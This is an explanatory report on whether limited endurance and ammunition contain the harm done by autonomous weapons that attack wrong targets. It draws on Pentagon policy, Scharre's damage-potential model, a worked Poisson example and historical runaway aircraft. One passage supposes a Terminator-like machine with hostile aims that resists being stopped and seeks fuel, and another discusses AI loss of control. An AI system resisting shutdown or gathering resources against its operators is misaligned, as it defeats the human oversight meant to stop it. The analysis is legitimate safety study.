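# Autonomous weapons that attack the wrong targets: does limited endurance contain the damage?

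## The endurance argument and what "rogue" means

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It carries a limited supply of fuel or battery power and ammunition, and it stops when these run out. Some people therefore argue that there is little to fear from rogue military AI, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target will run out of power or ammunition before it does much harm. Whether they are right depends on what causes weapons to attack the wrong targets, what stops them, and how much harm they do first.

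Military planners are moving towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026. Its drafters think the speed of future war "may require" completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets on its own.

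### Who picks the target, and who can stop the weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved, much as a car's parking assistant steers into a space the driver has picked. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own while a person watches and can stop it, like a self-driving car with an attentive driver at the wheel. An unsupervised autonomous weapon is like a thermostat that runs the heating all day in an empty house, where the owner finds out only in the evening whether it worked properly. Scharre (2016) uses both the car and the thermostat comparisons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security. He cautions that at highway speed in dense traffic, the steering wheel gives an inattentive driver only an illusion of control.

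*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, draws nearly the same lines. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose a group of targets instead of a single one, but only a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too general, and a weapon that searches for targets on that instruction counts as autonomous. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further guidance from the crew, count as semi-autonomous as long as the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the chosen targets. A person may therefore have chosen the target and still be unable to call the missile back. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which assumes that the operators can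 act quickly enough.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 directive removed only one word from the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon. Future changes may come faster. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

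The Department of Defense calls an attack on the wrong target an "unintended engagement", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition also covers attacks on the right target that do more harm to bystanders than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Because it depends on what the people in charge intended, a weapon can work perfectly and still produce an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition, which Scharre quotes, mentioned resulting damage, but the 2023 definition does not, so a missile fired at a friendly aircraft would now seem to count even if it missed. The endurance argument is about harm, so only unintended engagements that caused harm are relevant to it.

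### Malfunction, bad instructions and the Terminator

People use "rogue" for at least three different things, and the empty tank bears on each of them differently.

The simplest kind is a malfunction, in which a broken part or a software error keeps the machine from working as its designers intended. Scharre recounts that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, because nobody had caught the problem in testing. The F-22s attacked nothing, but a comparable error in a weapon's targeting software could make it identify a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

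In a specification failure, the system does what people told or trained it to do, but that isn't what they wanted. The roboticist Noel Sharkey gives a harmless example in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers were using pricing programs that each raised a book's price whenever the other did. Both programs followed their rules exactly, and within a week the price of an out-of-print book that usually sold for about $50 had reached $23,698,655.93 before anyone noticed. Likewise, a weapon instructed to attack any source of a certain radar signal would do so whether or not the radar belonged to an air-defence battery.

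"Rogue" can also mean a machine like the Terminator, from the 1984 film in which a military computer network turns on its makers. Such a machine has hostile aims of its own and resists attempts to stop it. Unlike a weapon with a faulty sensor, it might look for fuel if it were clever enough, because it could achieve little with an empty tank. Relying on limited endurance to stop it therefore means assuming that it cannot find a way to refuel.

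A control failure, in which people cannot direct, recall or stop a system in time, can accompany any of the three, even if the machine isn't trying to gain control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and they can lose it to systems far below superintelligence. For example, if an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, its operators can no longer abort the mission, and the drone flies on under its last instructions. Chin and colleagues also note that most writing on AI "loss of control" is about capable AI systems with the wrong goals taking over. The same phrase can therefore appear in a report on drone jamming and in a paper on human extinction.

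People who want to restrict autonomous weapons mostly worry about malfunctions, bad instructions and loss of control. Sharkey, who has campaigned for a ban since 2009, writes in Scientific American that these weapons are not "self-aware, humanoid 'Terminator' robots conspiring to take over". He worries about jamming, decoys, false GPS signals, and what happens when two sides' secret combat algorithms interact at high speed. In 2015 a journalist who had covered the movement wrote, in Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, that apart from some fringe elements most critics "aren't afraid of a Terminator-style robot uprising". This is one reporter's impression, but it fits the objections he went on to describe. The Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a ban, warned that cheap autonomous weapons would spread as Kalashnikov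 rifles have. The political scientist Heather Roff feared that commanders would pass off atrocities as glitches. The concerns have changed little since. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) lists unpredictable behaviour, weak human control and wars that escalate quickly.

The signatures on the 2015 letter are better evidence than the reporter's impression. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the machine-learning methods behind modern AI, had told the same reporter that they considered apocalyptic fears about AI largely irrelevant and bad for their field, yet both signed the letter on weapons. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who did hold those fears, signed it too, so the two camps have always overlapped. They probably overlap more now, since Chin and colleagues list Bengio among those who argue that AI poses catastrophic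 or existential risks. Still, showing that a drone cannot become the Terminator does not answer Sharkey or Roff.

The Pentagon's account of what can go wrong is closer to Sharkey's than to the film's. Its definition of "failure" lists human error, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, but not a machine with aims of its own.

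### The argument in steps

Two terms help in setting out the case for comfort. Endurance is how long a weapon can keep operating before its fuel, battery or built-in timer ends. Magazine depth is how many attacks it can make before its ammunition is gone, which for a single-use munition is one. The endurance argument then goes:

1. Every weapon has a finite operating life.
2. A weapon can do harm only while it operates.
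3. A weapon cannot refuel, rearm or copy itself.
4. So the harm that a misdirected weapon can do is bounded, and the bound is small.

The argument is usually implicit. Federico Borsari comes near it in an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. He is sceptical of alarm about killer robots, partly because "physics still matters". Onboard computing needs battery capacity, and designers have to trade endurance against size, range, speed, payload and cost. But he concludes from this that autonomy will change warfare more slowly and less evenly than people expect, not that limited endurance contains the damage. He does think that limited use of autonomous weapons partly reduces the risks, but by that he means using them for few kinds of mission and target, not keeping their flights short. Scharre also considers a weapon running out of ammunition, but he treats this as the worst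 case, in which the weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets, perhaps over a wide area, until its magazine is empty.

A weapon's operating life is finite, but it can be long. The uncrewed American warship Sea Hunter sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back in 2019, and a fault in an armed vessel of that kind could cause damage for far longer than one in a small battery-powered drone. The US Department of Defense requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input, so American policy does not rely on limited fuel alone.

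The endurance argument also depends on what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the fault lies in the software that assigns targets, a drone running out of fuel does little to contain the damage, because the same software can send another. An AI model that advises a headquarters has no fuel limit.

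There is also reason to doubt that a weapon can do harm only while it is operating. An unexploded warhead can kill someone long after the drone that carried it has crashed. People may also respond to an attack with attacks of their own, using fully fueled weapons. In Scientific American, Sharkey imagines such a case in 2040, when a sensor glitch on an autonomous tank near Russia's western border brings down an airliner. Autonomous forces on both sides react, and 22 minutes later tanks are closing on Helsinki, Kyiv and four other capitals. The scenario is fictional and isn't evidence of how likely such a war is. But it doesn't require any weapon to have unusual endurance, since a single tank of fuel lasts much longer than 22 minutes.

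The US Navy's X-47B, an uncrewed jet, could take on fuel in the air. A ground crew may also refuel and rearm a faulty weapon without noticing the fault. No present weapon copies itself, but factories build many weapons of each type, and a software flaw in one is likely to exist in all the others. If the flaw makes many of them fail in the same way at the same time, this shared failure can multiply the harm much as self-copying would.

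The last step contains a jump. "Bounded" does not entail "small". Suppose that *n* weapons share a fault, that each can make at most *a* attacks before it stops, and that no attack does more than *h* harm. Then

direct harm ≤ *n* × *a* × *h*.

The three premises, if they hold, guarantee that *a* is a finite number. They give no information about *n* or *h*. Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance with a quadcopter armed with a pistol. Both run dry eventually, and the harm each could do first is hardly comparable. (His fuller model of "damage potential" also takes account of speed, reach and the delay before people step in.)

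The number of missiles a drone carries, rather than its fuel, may set *a*. Suppose a drone has four missiles and 20 hours of fuel, and can fire once a minute. If it mistakes a refugee column for a military convoy, it can fire all four missiles within four minutes. Cutting its load to one missile would save lives, but cutting its endurance to one hour would not. If 50 such drones share the flaw, they could fire up to 200 missiles.

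Limited endurance reduces the damage only if the weapon would otherwise have kept attacking, which requires that it still has ammunition and that nobody has already stopped it. It is uncertain how often people would stop it sooner. The US Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon projects that use AI, and those on three of them did not know whether their project would have continuous monitoring after deployment, KJZZ reported in October 2026. The sample was small, given that there are more than 300 such projects, and it included some at an early stage and some that were not weapons.

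## Radar-hunting weapons: a missile, a loitering munition and a drone compared

Air-defence radars reveal their position whenever they transmit, and anti-radar weapons home in on the signal. In his 2016 study, Scharre compares four of these weapons, two real and two hypothetical, that could all use the same seeker (the sensor that finds and follows a target) and the same targeting software. He supposes that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Because the fault is the same in all four, any difference in harm must come from how long and how far each weapon searches, how many shots it has, and whether a person must approve them.

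### The four weapons

The High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) is an American missile that fighter aircraft fire at enemy radars. It weighs 800 pounds and has a range of more than 30 miles, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM*, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The crew do not have to guide it after launch, but its seeker has a limited field of view and it cannot linger, so it is useful only if they fire it at a known or likely radar. If they do this properly, it will hit only the radar they intended, which is why Scharre classes it as semi-autonomous.

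The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a single-use flying weapon that circles an area looking for a target and then dives into it. Its crew need to know only roughly where enemy radars might be. Scharre gives its flight time as over two and a half hours. It is an autonomous weapon because no person picks the radar it hits.

The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that could carry several missiles, return to base and fly again. Scharre thinks such a drone might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles. One version is semi-autonomous. When it finds a radar, it radios the data to a controller, perhaps with an image of the target and its surroundings, and fires a HARM-like missile only if the controller approves. The other fires without human approval.

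The faulty software would affect the four weapons differently. A HARM can hit a wrong target only if one happens to be in front of its seeker during a few minutes of flight, and if it hits one, the crew can stop firing HARMs. A Harpy has far more time to come across a wrong target and searches far more ground, but it can attack only one. The semi-autonomous drone searches as widely as a Harpy, but a controller has to approve each target and can refuse all further attacks as soon as something looks wrong. The autonomous drone can go on attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

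The weapons also differ when the seeker works perfectly. A crew about to fire a HARM can consider whether that particular radar is in a city or near civilians, while a crew launching a Harpy can judge only the area as a whole. If the enemy has parked a radar beside a hospital, a Harpy may dive at it as programmed. That would be a specification failure, since "attack radars of this type in this area" doesn't account for the hospital, which the crew would have cared about.

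### Damage potential

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. He says it depends on five factors.

The first is inherent hazard, or how much harm the weapon can do when it attacks the wrong target. This depends on its armament, its surroundings and the kind of target it looks for. A weapon that hunts people is more dangerous to civilians than one that hunts radars.

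Weapons also differ in how quickly a person can correct a failure. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person can see the result of one attack before approving the next. With a supervised weapon, the delay includes any lag in the radio link and the time the operator takes to notice the fault and work out what to do. With an unsupervised weapon, nobody can step in, so the fault lasts for the rest of the flight.

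A weapon that engages targets faster can make more attacks during that delay, up to the limit set by its magazine depth. Its geographic reach determines how many possible wrong targets it can get to.

The previous section's formula limits direct harm to at most *n* × *a* × *h*. Inherent hazard corresponds to *h*, and magazine depth limits *a*. The other three factors affect how much of the magazine the weapon uses. A fast correction can prevent harm even when the magazine is full, and a delay matters less when the magazine is empty.

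Endurance isn't on the list of five, but it sets the longest possible time to correction when nobody can switch the weapon off.

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues list long range and long missions among the features that make an autonomous weapon hazardous, because a weapon hundreds or thousands of miles from its control station may fight for a long time without direct supervision. They include limits on operating time among the safeguards, along with remote deactivation. This partly supports the endurance argument, since a shorter flight is safer, other things being equal. But a time limit chosen for safety may be much shorter than the fuel would allow.

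### The Harpy now flies for longer

The figure of two and a half hours is out of date. In 2016, IAI unveiled a new Harpy with an improved seeker in the airframe of a sister weapon, the Harop, partly so that it could loiter for longer. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* put the new loitering time at about six hours. Palladyne AI, an American company with exclusive rights to build and sell these weapons in the United States, now lists six to nine hours for the Harpy and a range of 200 to 1,000 km.

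IAI claims an endurance of up to nine hours for the Harpy, according to Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026). IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises "extended loitering capability" without giving a number, but IAI's *HAROP* (2025) gives nine hours for the Harop, whose airframe the Harpy uses. Nine hours is therefore a reasonable figure for the current Harpy, though it is the maker's maximum, not an independent test result.

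Longer flights help the Harpy catch air-defence radars, which crews switch on only long enough to get a fix. Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, told Breaking Defense that a Harpy can circle for hours until an enemy crew switches its radar on. The longer it waits, the more radars it will catch and, if its seeker is faulty, the more wrong targets. The maker therefore had a good military reason to lengthen the flight time, which more than tripled between Scharre's figure and the current one. The endurance argument, however, treats short flights as a fact of physics that keeps people safe.

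Better sensors and guidance can also help a missile deal with a radar that switches off, even if the missile can't search for hours. The HARM's successor, the AARGM, uses a seeker with more than one kind of sensor for this purpose, according to NAVAIR's *AARGM*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command. In 2013 the manufacturer Raytheon also began converting existing HARMs to a version with better satellite and inertial guidance and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-88 HARM*, "reduced risk of collateral damage".

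### A worked example

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Suppose a weapon's faulty seeker mistakes certain harmless objects for enemy radars, and nobody intervenes. The weapon meets these objects at random, at an average rate of 0.2 per hour (one every five hours), and attacks each one it meets until it runs out of ammunition.

If the encounters are independent of one another and the rate stays constant, the number of wrong targets the weapon meets in *T* hours follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen at random at a steady average rate. The chance of meeting none is e^(−0.2*T*), so

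chance of at least one wrong attack = 1 − e^(−0.2*T*).

A HARM flies for 4.5 minutes, or 0.075 hours, so its chance of a wrong attack is 1 − e^(−0.015), or about 1.5%. The table gives the same calculation for the other weapons, assuming that the autonomous drone carries six missiles.

| Weapon | Flight time | Chance of at least one wrong attack | Average number of wrong attacks | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
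| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 1.5% | 0.015 | 1 |
| Harpy (Scharre's figure) | 2.5 hours | 39% | 0.39 | 1 |
| Harpy (current maximum) | 9 hours | 83% | 0.83 | 1 |
| Autonomous drone | 8 hours | 80% | 1.6 | 6 |
| Autonomous drone | 24 hours | 99% | 4.4 | 6 |

In 24 hours the drone would meet an average of 4.8 wrong targets. It would attack an average of 4.4 of them, because it would sometimes meet more than six and run out of missiles.

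A weapon that can search for longer is more likely to attack a wrong target, but the number of munitions it carries limits how many wrong attacks it can make. The nine-hour Harpy and the eight-hour drone are about equally likely to attack something they shouldn't, but the drone makes almost twice as many wrong attacks on average and could make six. Scharre conflates the likelihood of a wrong attack with the number possible when he says that a Harpy has more damage potential than a HARM because it has longer to search. Each can destroy only one wrong target, so with equal warheads their worst outcomes are the same, although the Harpy's longer search makes that outcome more likely.

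How much endurance matters also depends on how often wrong targets turn up. At 0.2 per hour, the drone would need 30 hours on average to use up six missiles, so it will usually land from a 24-hour flight with at least one left. Cutting the flight to eight hours would reduce the average number of wrong attacks from 4.4 to 1.6, so here limiting endurance does save lives. If wrong targets turned up ten times as often, at two per hour, the drone would fire practically all six missiles whether it flew for 8 hours or 24, and only a smaller magazine or a quicker correction would help. Limited endurance therefore gives good protection only when mistakes are rare. The drone in the previous section that fired four missiles at a refugee column in four minutes is an extreme example of frequent mistakes.

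### What the example leaves out

The biggest simplification is the use of a single encounter rate. A HARM flies faster than a Harpy and covers more ground each minute, which raises its rate of encountering wrong targets, but its field of view is limited and its crew have pointed it at a likely radar, which lower that rate. The true rates for the two weapons could therefore differ greatly. Wrong targets also tend to cluster, so a weapon may meet many ships' radars near a busy port but none for hours over open desert.

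The example also contains no real enemy radars. A Harpy that finds one before it finds a wrong target will dive into it and can't attack anything else. If real radars turn up as often as wrong targets, the chance that a nine-hour Harpy ends its flight on a wrong target falls from 83% to 49%, and it stays below 50% however long the Harpy flies. Real radars would also use up some of the drone's missiles.

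Military engineers have used similar models for a different purpose, to work out how to use the munitions most effectively. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a thesis for the US Air Force, considered a munition searching for a target among false targets that follow a Poisson distribution. Kish, Jacques and Pachter, in *Establishment of a system operating characteristic for autonomous wide area search munitions*, used either a Poisson or a uniform distribution to model encounters. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, by Jacques, points out that every attack destroys the munition, so one that dives at a false target cannot go on to find a real one. For the same reason, a Harpy can make at most one wrong attack.

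The percentages are not estimates for real weapons. If the rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.002 per hour, the chance of a wrong attack would be 0.015% for the HARM, 0.5% for a Harpy flying for two and a half hours and 4.7% for the 24-hour drone. The drone would still be about 300 times as likely as the missile to attack a wrong target. When mistakes are rare, the chance of one is nearly proportional to flight time, so the weapons' relative risks barely depend on the rate, provided that it is similar for each weapon.

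The rate is also the hardest thing to find out. Scharre warns policymakers to distrust any confident estimate of such risks, and cites the physicist Richard Feynman's account of the space shuttle. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while its managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Columbia was lost fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests that the engineers' estimate was more accurate.

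### Approving targets and calling weapons back

The table omits the semi-autonomous drone because its record would depend on the controller who approves its targets. If the controller rejects nine out of ten wrong targets, the rate of wrong attacks falls from 0.2 to 0.02 per hour. A 24-hour flight then has a 38% chance of at least one wrong attack, about the same as a Harpy that flies for two and a half hours with nobody checking its targets. The average number of wrong attacks falls from 4.4 to about 0.5. It would probably fall further, because a controller who learned that the drone had hit something harmless could reject all its later targets.

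This works only if the controller really checks each target. Scharre assumes that the person has enough information to make a proper decision and doesn't just approve targets without thinking. If the controller approved every target, the semi-autonomous drone would attack the same wrong targets as the autonomous one.

A Harpy's crew have no such check once it is in the air. They can decline to launch more, but Scharre notes that it may not be possible to recall those already flying. IAI's marketing is consistent with this, describing the Harpy as "Fire and Forget" and "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" without mentioning any way to abort an attack. For the Harop, IAI advertises a remote operator who can call off the attack. A short sales brochure may leave out some features, so the omission doesn't prove that a crew can never call a Harpy back.

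There are understandable reasons to build a weapon this way. The Harpy doesn't need a radio link, because its seeker can detect a radar, identify it and steer towards it without help. It also flies near air defences, where an enemy is likely to jam any link. Scharre thinks it would be strange, though, to cut the link on purpose to stop hackers from using it to take over the weapon. Hackers could still introduce malicious software during maintenance, for instance on a USB drive, and the weapon's owners would have given up their own means of regaining control.

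The illustration shows how much a working link could reduce the risk. Suppose a crew launches a Harpy with nine hours of fuel and learns of the fault half an hour later. If they can abort then, the chance that the weapon has already attacked a wrong target is about 10%, compared with 83% over the whole flight if they can't. An abort command would reduce the risk here as much as cutting the fuel supply by more than 90%, while still letting a Harpy without the fault search for its full nine hours.

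A radar-hunting weapon that can break off an attack and try again already exists. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes this smaller munition, which has a radar seeker, a camera and a "Man in the Loop". It flies for only one hour. The camera probably helps, because an operator who can see the target is more likely to recognise a mistake than one who knows only that something is transmitting.

Wolff told Breaking Defense that Palladyne also wants to add software that would let the larger Harpy share sensor data with other drones, aircraft and control consoles. Such a link could in principle also carry an abort command, though Wolff described only data-sharing. It is hard to tell from the marketing how much control a crew would have. In their joint announcement, Palladyne AI (2026) and IAI called both the Harpy and the Harop "designed for autonomous operation", even though IAI sells the Harop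 as a weapon with a person in control of the attack.

A weapon that nobody can recall may cause trouble without attacking anything. Scharre compares a malfunctioning autonomous weapon to a "mad guard dog" that no longer obeys commands. He credits the researcher John Borrie with the point that such a weapon could act like an accidental minefield spread over a wide area. If an army learned that its Harpies could not tell friendly radars from enemy ones, it might have to keep its own radars off until the Harpies had come down, leaving itself open to air attack. Limited endurance would clearly help here, because a Harpy runs out of fuel within hours, while a mine can stay dangerous for years.

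### Drones on patrol before a war

The Harpy's single use also affects safety, because its crew cannot get it back and so has no reason to launch it unless they want it to destroy something. Scharre says that launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use lethal force, even though nobody knows which radar it will hit.

A reusable drone, by contrast, can patrol and come home, so its owners could send it to a tense border before any fighting has begun. If it is armed and needs no approval to fire, whether a war starts might in effect depend on its software. Scharre accepts that countries may choose not to send such drones on peacetime patrols but finds it plausible that they would use them in a crisis. No pilot would be at risk, and the drone could react quickly to an attack and defend itself even if the enemy jammed its communications.

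Even with a working seeker, the drone might correctly identify an enemy air-defence radar and destroy it when its commanders did not intend to attack anyone. Under the Department of Defense's definition, that is an unintended engagement, and it could escalate the crisis. A small fuel tank or magazine doesn't offer much protection, since one missile may be enough to cause that escalation.

A drone that lands after eight hours can also refuel and take off again, so the risk depends on the total flying time over a campaign, not the length of one flight. Suppose the fault causes a drone to attack a wrong target once in 1,000 flying hours on average. The chance of a wrong attack on a single eight-hour patrol is then 0.8%. If drones with the same fault take turns to keep one in the air day and night for 90 days, they fly 270 patrols, and the chance of at least one wrong attack rises to 88%. A crew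 that found the fault between flights could correct it, but a fault this rare might go unnoticed until it causes a wrong attack.

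## Aircraft and drones that flew on after control was lost

Several military aircraft have kept flying with nobody in control until their fuel ran out. They are the most direct test of the endurance argument, because in some cases only running out of fuel stopped them. Most of them held a course or flew towards coordinates that people had entered before take-off, whatever was below them, and did not select targets. Their crashes are therefore evidence about navigation and about fuel as a way of stopping an aircraft, but not about how often a weapon that looks for its own targets would choose a wrong one.

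### The Battle of Palmdale

On 16 August 1956, US Navy controllers at Point Mugu, on the Californian coast, launched an old radio-controlled Hellcat fighter as a target for missile tests over the Pacific. Soon after taking off at 11:34, it stopped responding to commands and began a gentle climbing turn towards Los Angeles. The transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft may have failed.

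The Navy had no aircraft available that could shoot down the drone, so it called Oxnard Air Force Base, five miles away. Two F-89D Scorpion interceptors took off, each with 104 unguided rockets, any one of which could have destroyed the drone. They caught up with it at 30,000 feet north-east of Los Angeles. The drone crossed the city, headed north-west and circled over the town of Santa Paula while the crews waited for it to reach open country.

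When it did, the crews tried to fire in automatic mode, but a design flaw in the fire-control system kept the rockets from launching. Then the drone turned back towards Los Angeles. The crews switched to manual, but technicians had removed the gun sights after the fire-control system was installed, so they had to aim by eye. They fired 84 rockets near Castaic, 64 near Newhall and the last 60 on the approach to Palmdale. A few glanced off the drone's belly without exploding. None brought it down, and the jets, by now low on fuel themselves, returned to base.

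The engine soon began to sputter, and the drone spiralled down into the desert eight miles east of Palmdale's airport. It cut three power cables just before it hit the ground and broke up in the sand.

The rockets did far more damage. Their warheads armed on firing, and searchers found only 15 of the 208 rockets that had not exploded. Some rockets set fire to oil sumps near Newhall, and the flames came within 300 feet of an explosives plant. In Palmdale, a piece of shrapnel flew through a woman's front window, bounced off the ceiling, went through a wall and ended up in a kitchen cupboard. Another rocket destroyed a truck just after the two men who had been eating in it moved to the shade of a tree. Nobody died, but the fires burned about 1,000 acres and took 500 firefighters two days to control.

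The endurance argument holds up well if one counts only the damage the drone itself did. It ran out of fuel after two fully armed jets had failed to stop it, and it damaged three cables. But the formula in the first section, *n* × *a* × *h*, covers only the harm done by the weapon itself, not the harm people do while trying to stop it, which was nearly all of the harm at Palmdale.

The Air Force had a reason to fire on the drone. The drone had already flown over Los Angeles once and was heading back when the crews opened fire. Its fuel supply guaranteed that it would come down that day, but nobody could tell where.

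### A pilotless MiG over western Europe

On 4 July 1989 Colonel Nikolai Skuridin took off on a training flight from a Soviet base near Kołobrzeg, on Poland's Baltic coast. The afterburner of his MiG-23 fighter failed, the aircraft lost power and was sinking, and he ejected at a height of 150 metres. The engine kept running, and the empty jet flew west on autopilot across East Germany and into West Germany, where the pilots of two American F-15s met it and reported that it had no crew.

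The F-15s followed the MiG over the Netherlands and into Belgium with orders to shoot it down. Britain sent a Phantom towards the Kent coast in case it crossed the Channel. Before anyone fired, the MiG ran short of fuel and began a slow turn to the south, and France put fighters on alert. It had flown about 900 km in a little over an hour when it crashed into a house in Bellegem, near Kortrijk. The crash killed Wim Delaere, a student of 18 or 19, who was asleep.

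Belgium protested that the Soviet Union had given no warning during the flight and had been slow to say whether the jet carried nuclear or toxic weapons. The Soviet Union later paid compensation equivalent to about €540,000.

A weapon can still do harm when it stops operating, and the endurance argument leaves this out. The MiG fired nothing, but it killed someone when it ran out of fuel and several tonnes of metal fell on a house. With less fuel it would have come down sooner, perhaps in a field and perhaps on a bigger town. The fuel limit did restrict the harm to a single crash.

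### The Tu-141 in Zagreb

On the night of 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Soviet-made Tu-141 drone crossed Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, Croatia. The Tu-141 is a jet-powered reconnaissance drone that weighs nearly six tonnes and has a range of about 1,000 km. It follows a route programmed before launch and normally lands by parachute for reuse. Croatian radar measured this one at 700 km/h. It flew over the three NATO countries for less than an hour, long enough at that speed to take it several hundred kilometres from the war.

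The drone ran out of fuel and crashed about 50 metres from a student residence. Nobody was hurt, but the impact damaged 96 parked cars. Croatian investigators reported in April that the drone's parachute had failed and that it was carrying an aerial bomb. They found no trace of a military explosive such as TNT and concluded that somebody had filled the bomb with an unconventional organic powder. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had earlier called the drone unarmed.

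The public still has no official explanation of why the drone flew to Zagreb. Russia and Ukraine denied that it was theirs, and Croatia's defence minister later told parliament that the NATO countries on its route had made the operator's identity a state secret. The Croatian news site Index.hr suggested that the drone's crew had meant to send it to Yarun, a place in Ukraine, and had entered the Zagreb district of Jarun by mistake. If so, this was a specification failure, because the drone flew to the destination its crew had entered. No published finding supports the theory.

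Hungarian and Romanian forces had both seen the drone on radar. Croatia's prime minister, Andrej Plenković, said they took it for another glitch after several false alarms in the preceding days. He also said it could have fallen on a nuclear power plant in Hungary. France and the United States sent fighters to Croatia within days, and the Croatian government decided to buy surface-to-air missiles urgently.

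### How far a stray aircraft can get

Suppose a drone cruises at 150 km/h and has two hours of fuel left when it goes astray. It can then travel

150 km/h × 2 h = 300 km,

and it could come down anywhere in a circle of that radius, whose area is

π × (300 km)² ≈ 283,000 km².

This area is larger than Romania. The calculation assumes still air, but a steady wind of 30 km/h would shift the circle 60 km downwind without changing its size. A drone reaches the edge of the circle only if it flies straight, as the MiG did. The Palmdale drone kept turning and never left southern California.

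Cutting the fuel to one hour's worth halves the radius and reduces the area to a quarter, about 71,000 km². Shorter endurance is therefore very effective at protecting distant places. But endurance alone is a poor guide to the area at risk, because speed matters just as much. The MiG flew for little more than one hour and covered 900 km, three times as far as the two-hour drone. A circle with that radius has an area of about 2.5 million km².

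The area an aircraft can reach also depends on when it goes astray. A drone flying to a target 1,000 km away has most of its fuel left if its navigation fails early in the flight. If the navigation fails halfway, the drone has at least 500 km of range left and can reach anywhere in a circle of some 785,000 km².

A single-use drone can hit only one place, however large the area it could reach. The size of that area determines how many people it might fly over and how many governments have to decide what to do. On 20 May 2026 Lithuania told people in and around Vilnius to take shelter because of one drone. Flights and trains stopped, schools took children to shelters and members of parliament took shelter underground. The drone disappeared from radar without hitting anything.

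### How jamming and spoofing move a drone

The long-range attack drones that Russia and Ukraine send at ports, refineries and power stations generally fly to stored coordinates. Some newer models can also recognise a target with a camera. The drones normally navigate using satellite systems such as the American GPS.

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km up and broadcast precise time signals, as Action News Jax's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* explains. A receiver calculates its position by comparing how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive. Jamming drowns out these signals with stronger radio noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver cannot work out where it is. Spoofing replaces them with imitations, so the receiver calculates the wrong position.

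A jammed drone can carry on by dead reckoning, which means estimating its position from its speed, heading and time elapsed. If the heading is off by one degree, the drone will be about 17 km off course after 1,000 km, and if it is off by three degrees, about 52 km. Some of Ukraine's targets in the spring of 2026 were as much as 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory, and Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) points out that flights of this length can magnify minor navigational errors.

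Spoofing can push a drone off course more systematically. Let *p* be the drone's true position, *t* its target and *e* the error that the false signals introduce. The autopilot has only the false position, *p* + *e*, and steers until this matches *t*. At that moment the drone's true position is

*p* = *t* − *e*.

A drone that navigates by false position signals misses its target by the size of the position error, in the opposite direction. If the signals put the drone 50 km north-east of where it really is, it will arrive 50 km south-west of its target. A drone aimed at the Russian port of Ust-Luga would end up in Estonia. In practice, the error can change as the drone flies in and out of the transmitter's range, and a good receiver may detect and reject the false signals.

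A jammed drone that never finds its target may fly on until it runs out of fuel. A spoofed drone may dive with fuel left when it reaches what it calculates to be the target. A smaller tank would then have made no difference, unless it was too small for the mission. Officials seldom say which happened.

Interference of this kind can also make several drones fail together, because a transmitter that protects a port affects every drone in range that relies on the same satellites. This can happen even if the drones have no software fault in common.

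### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland

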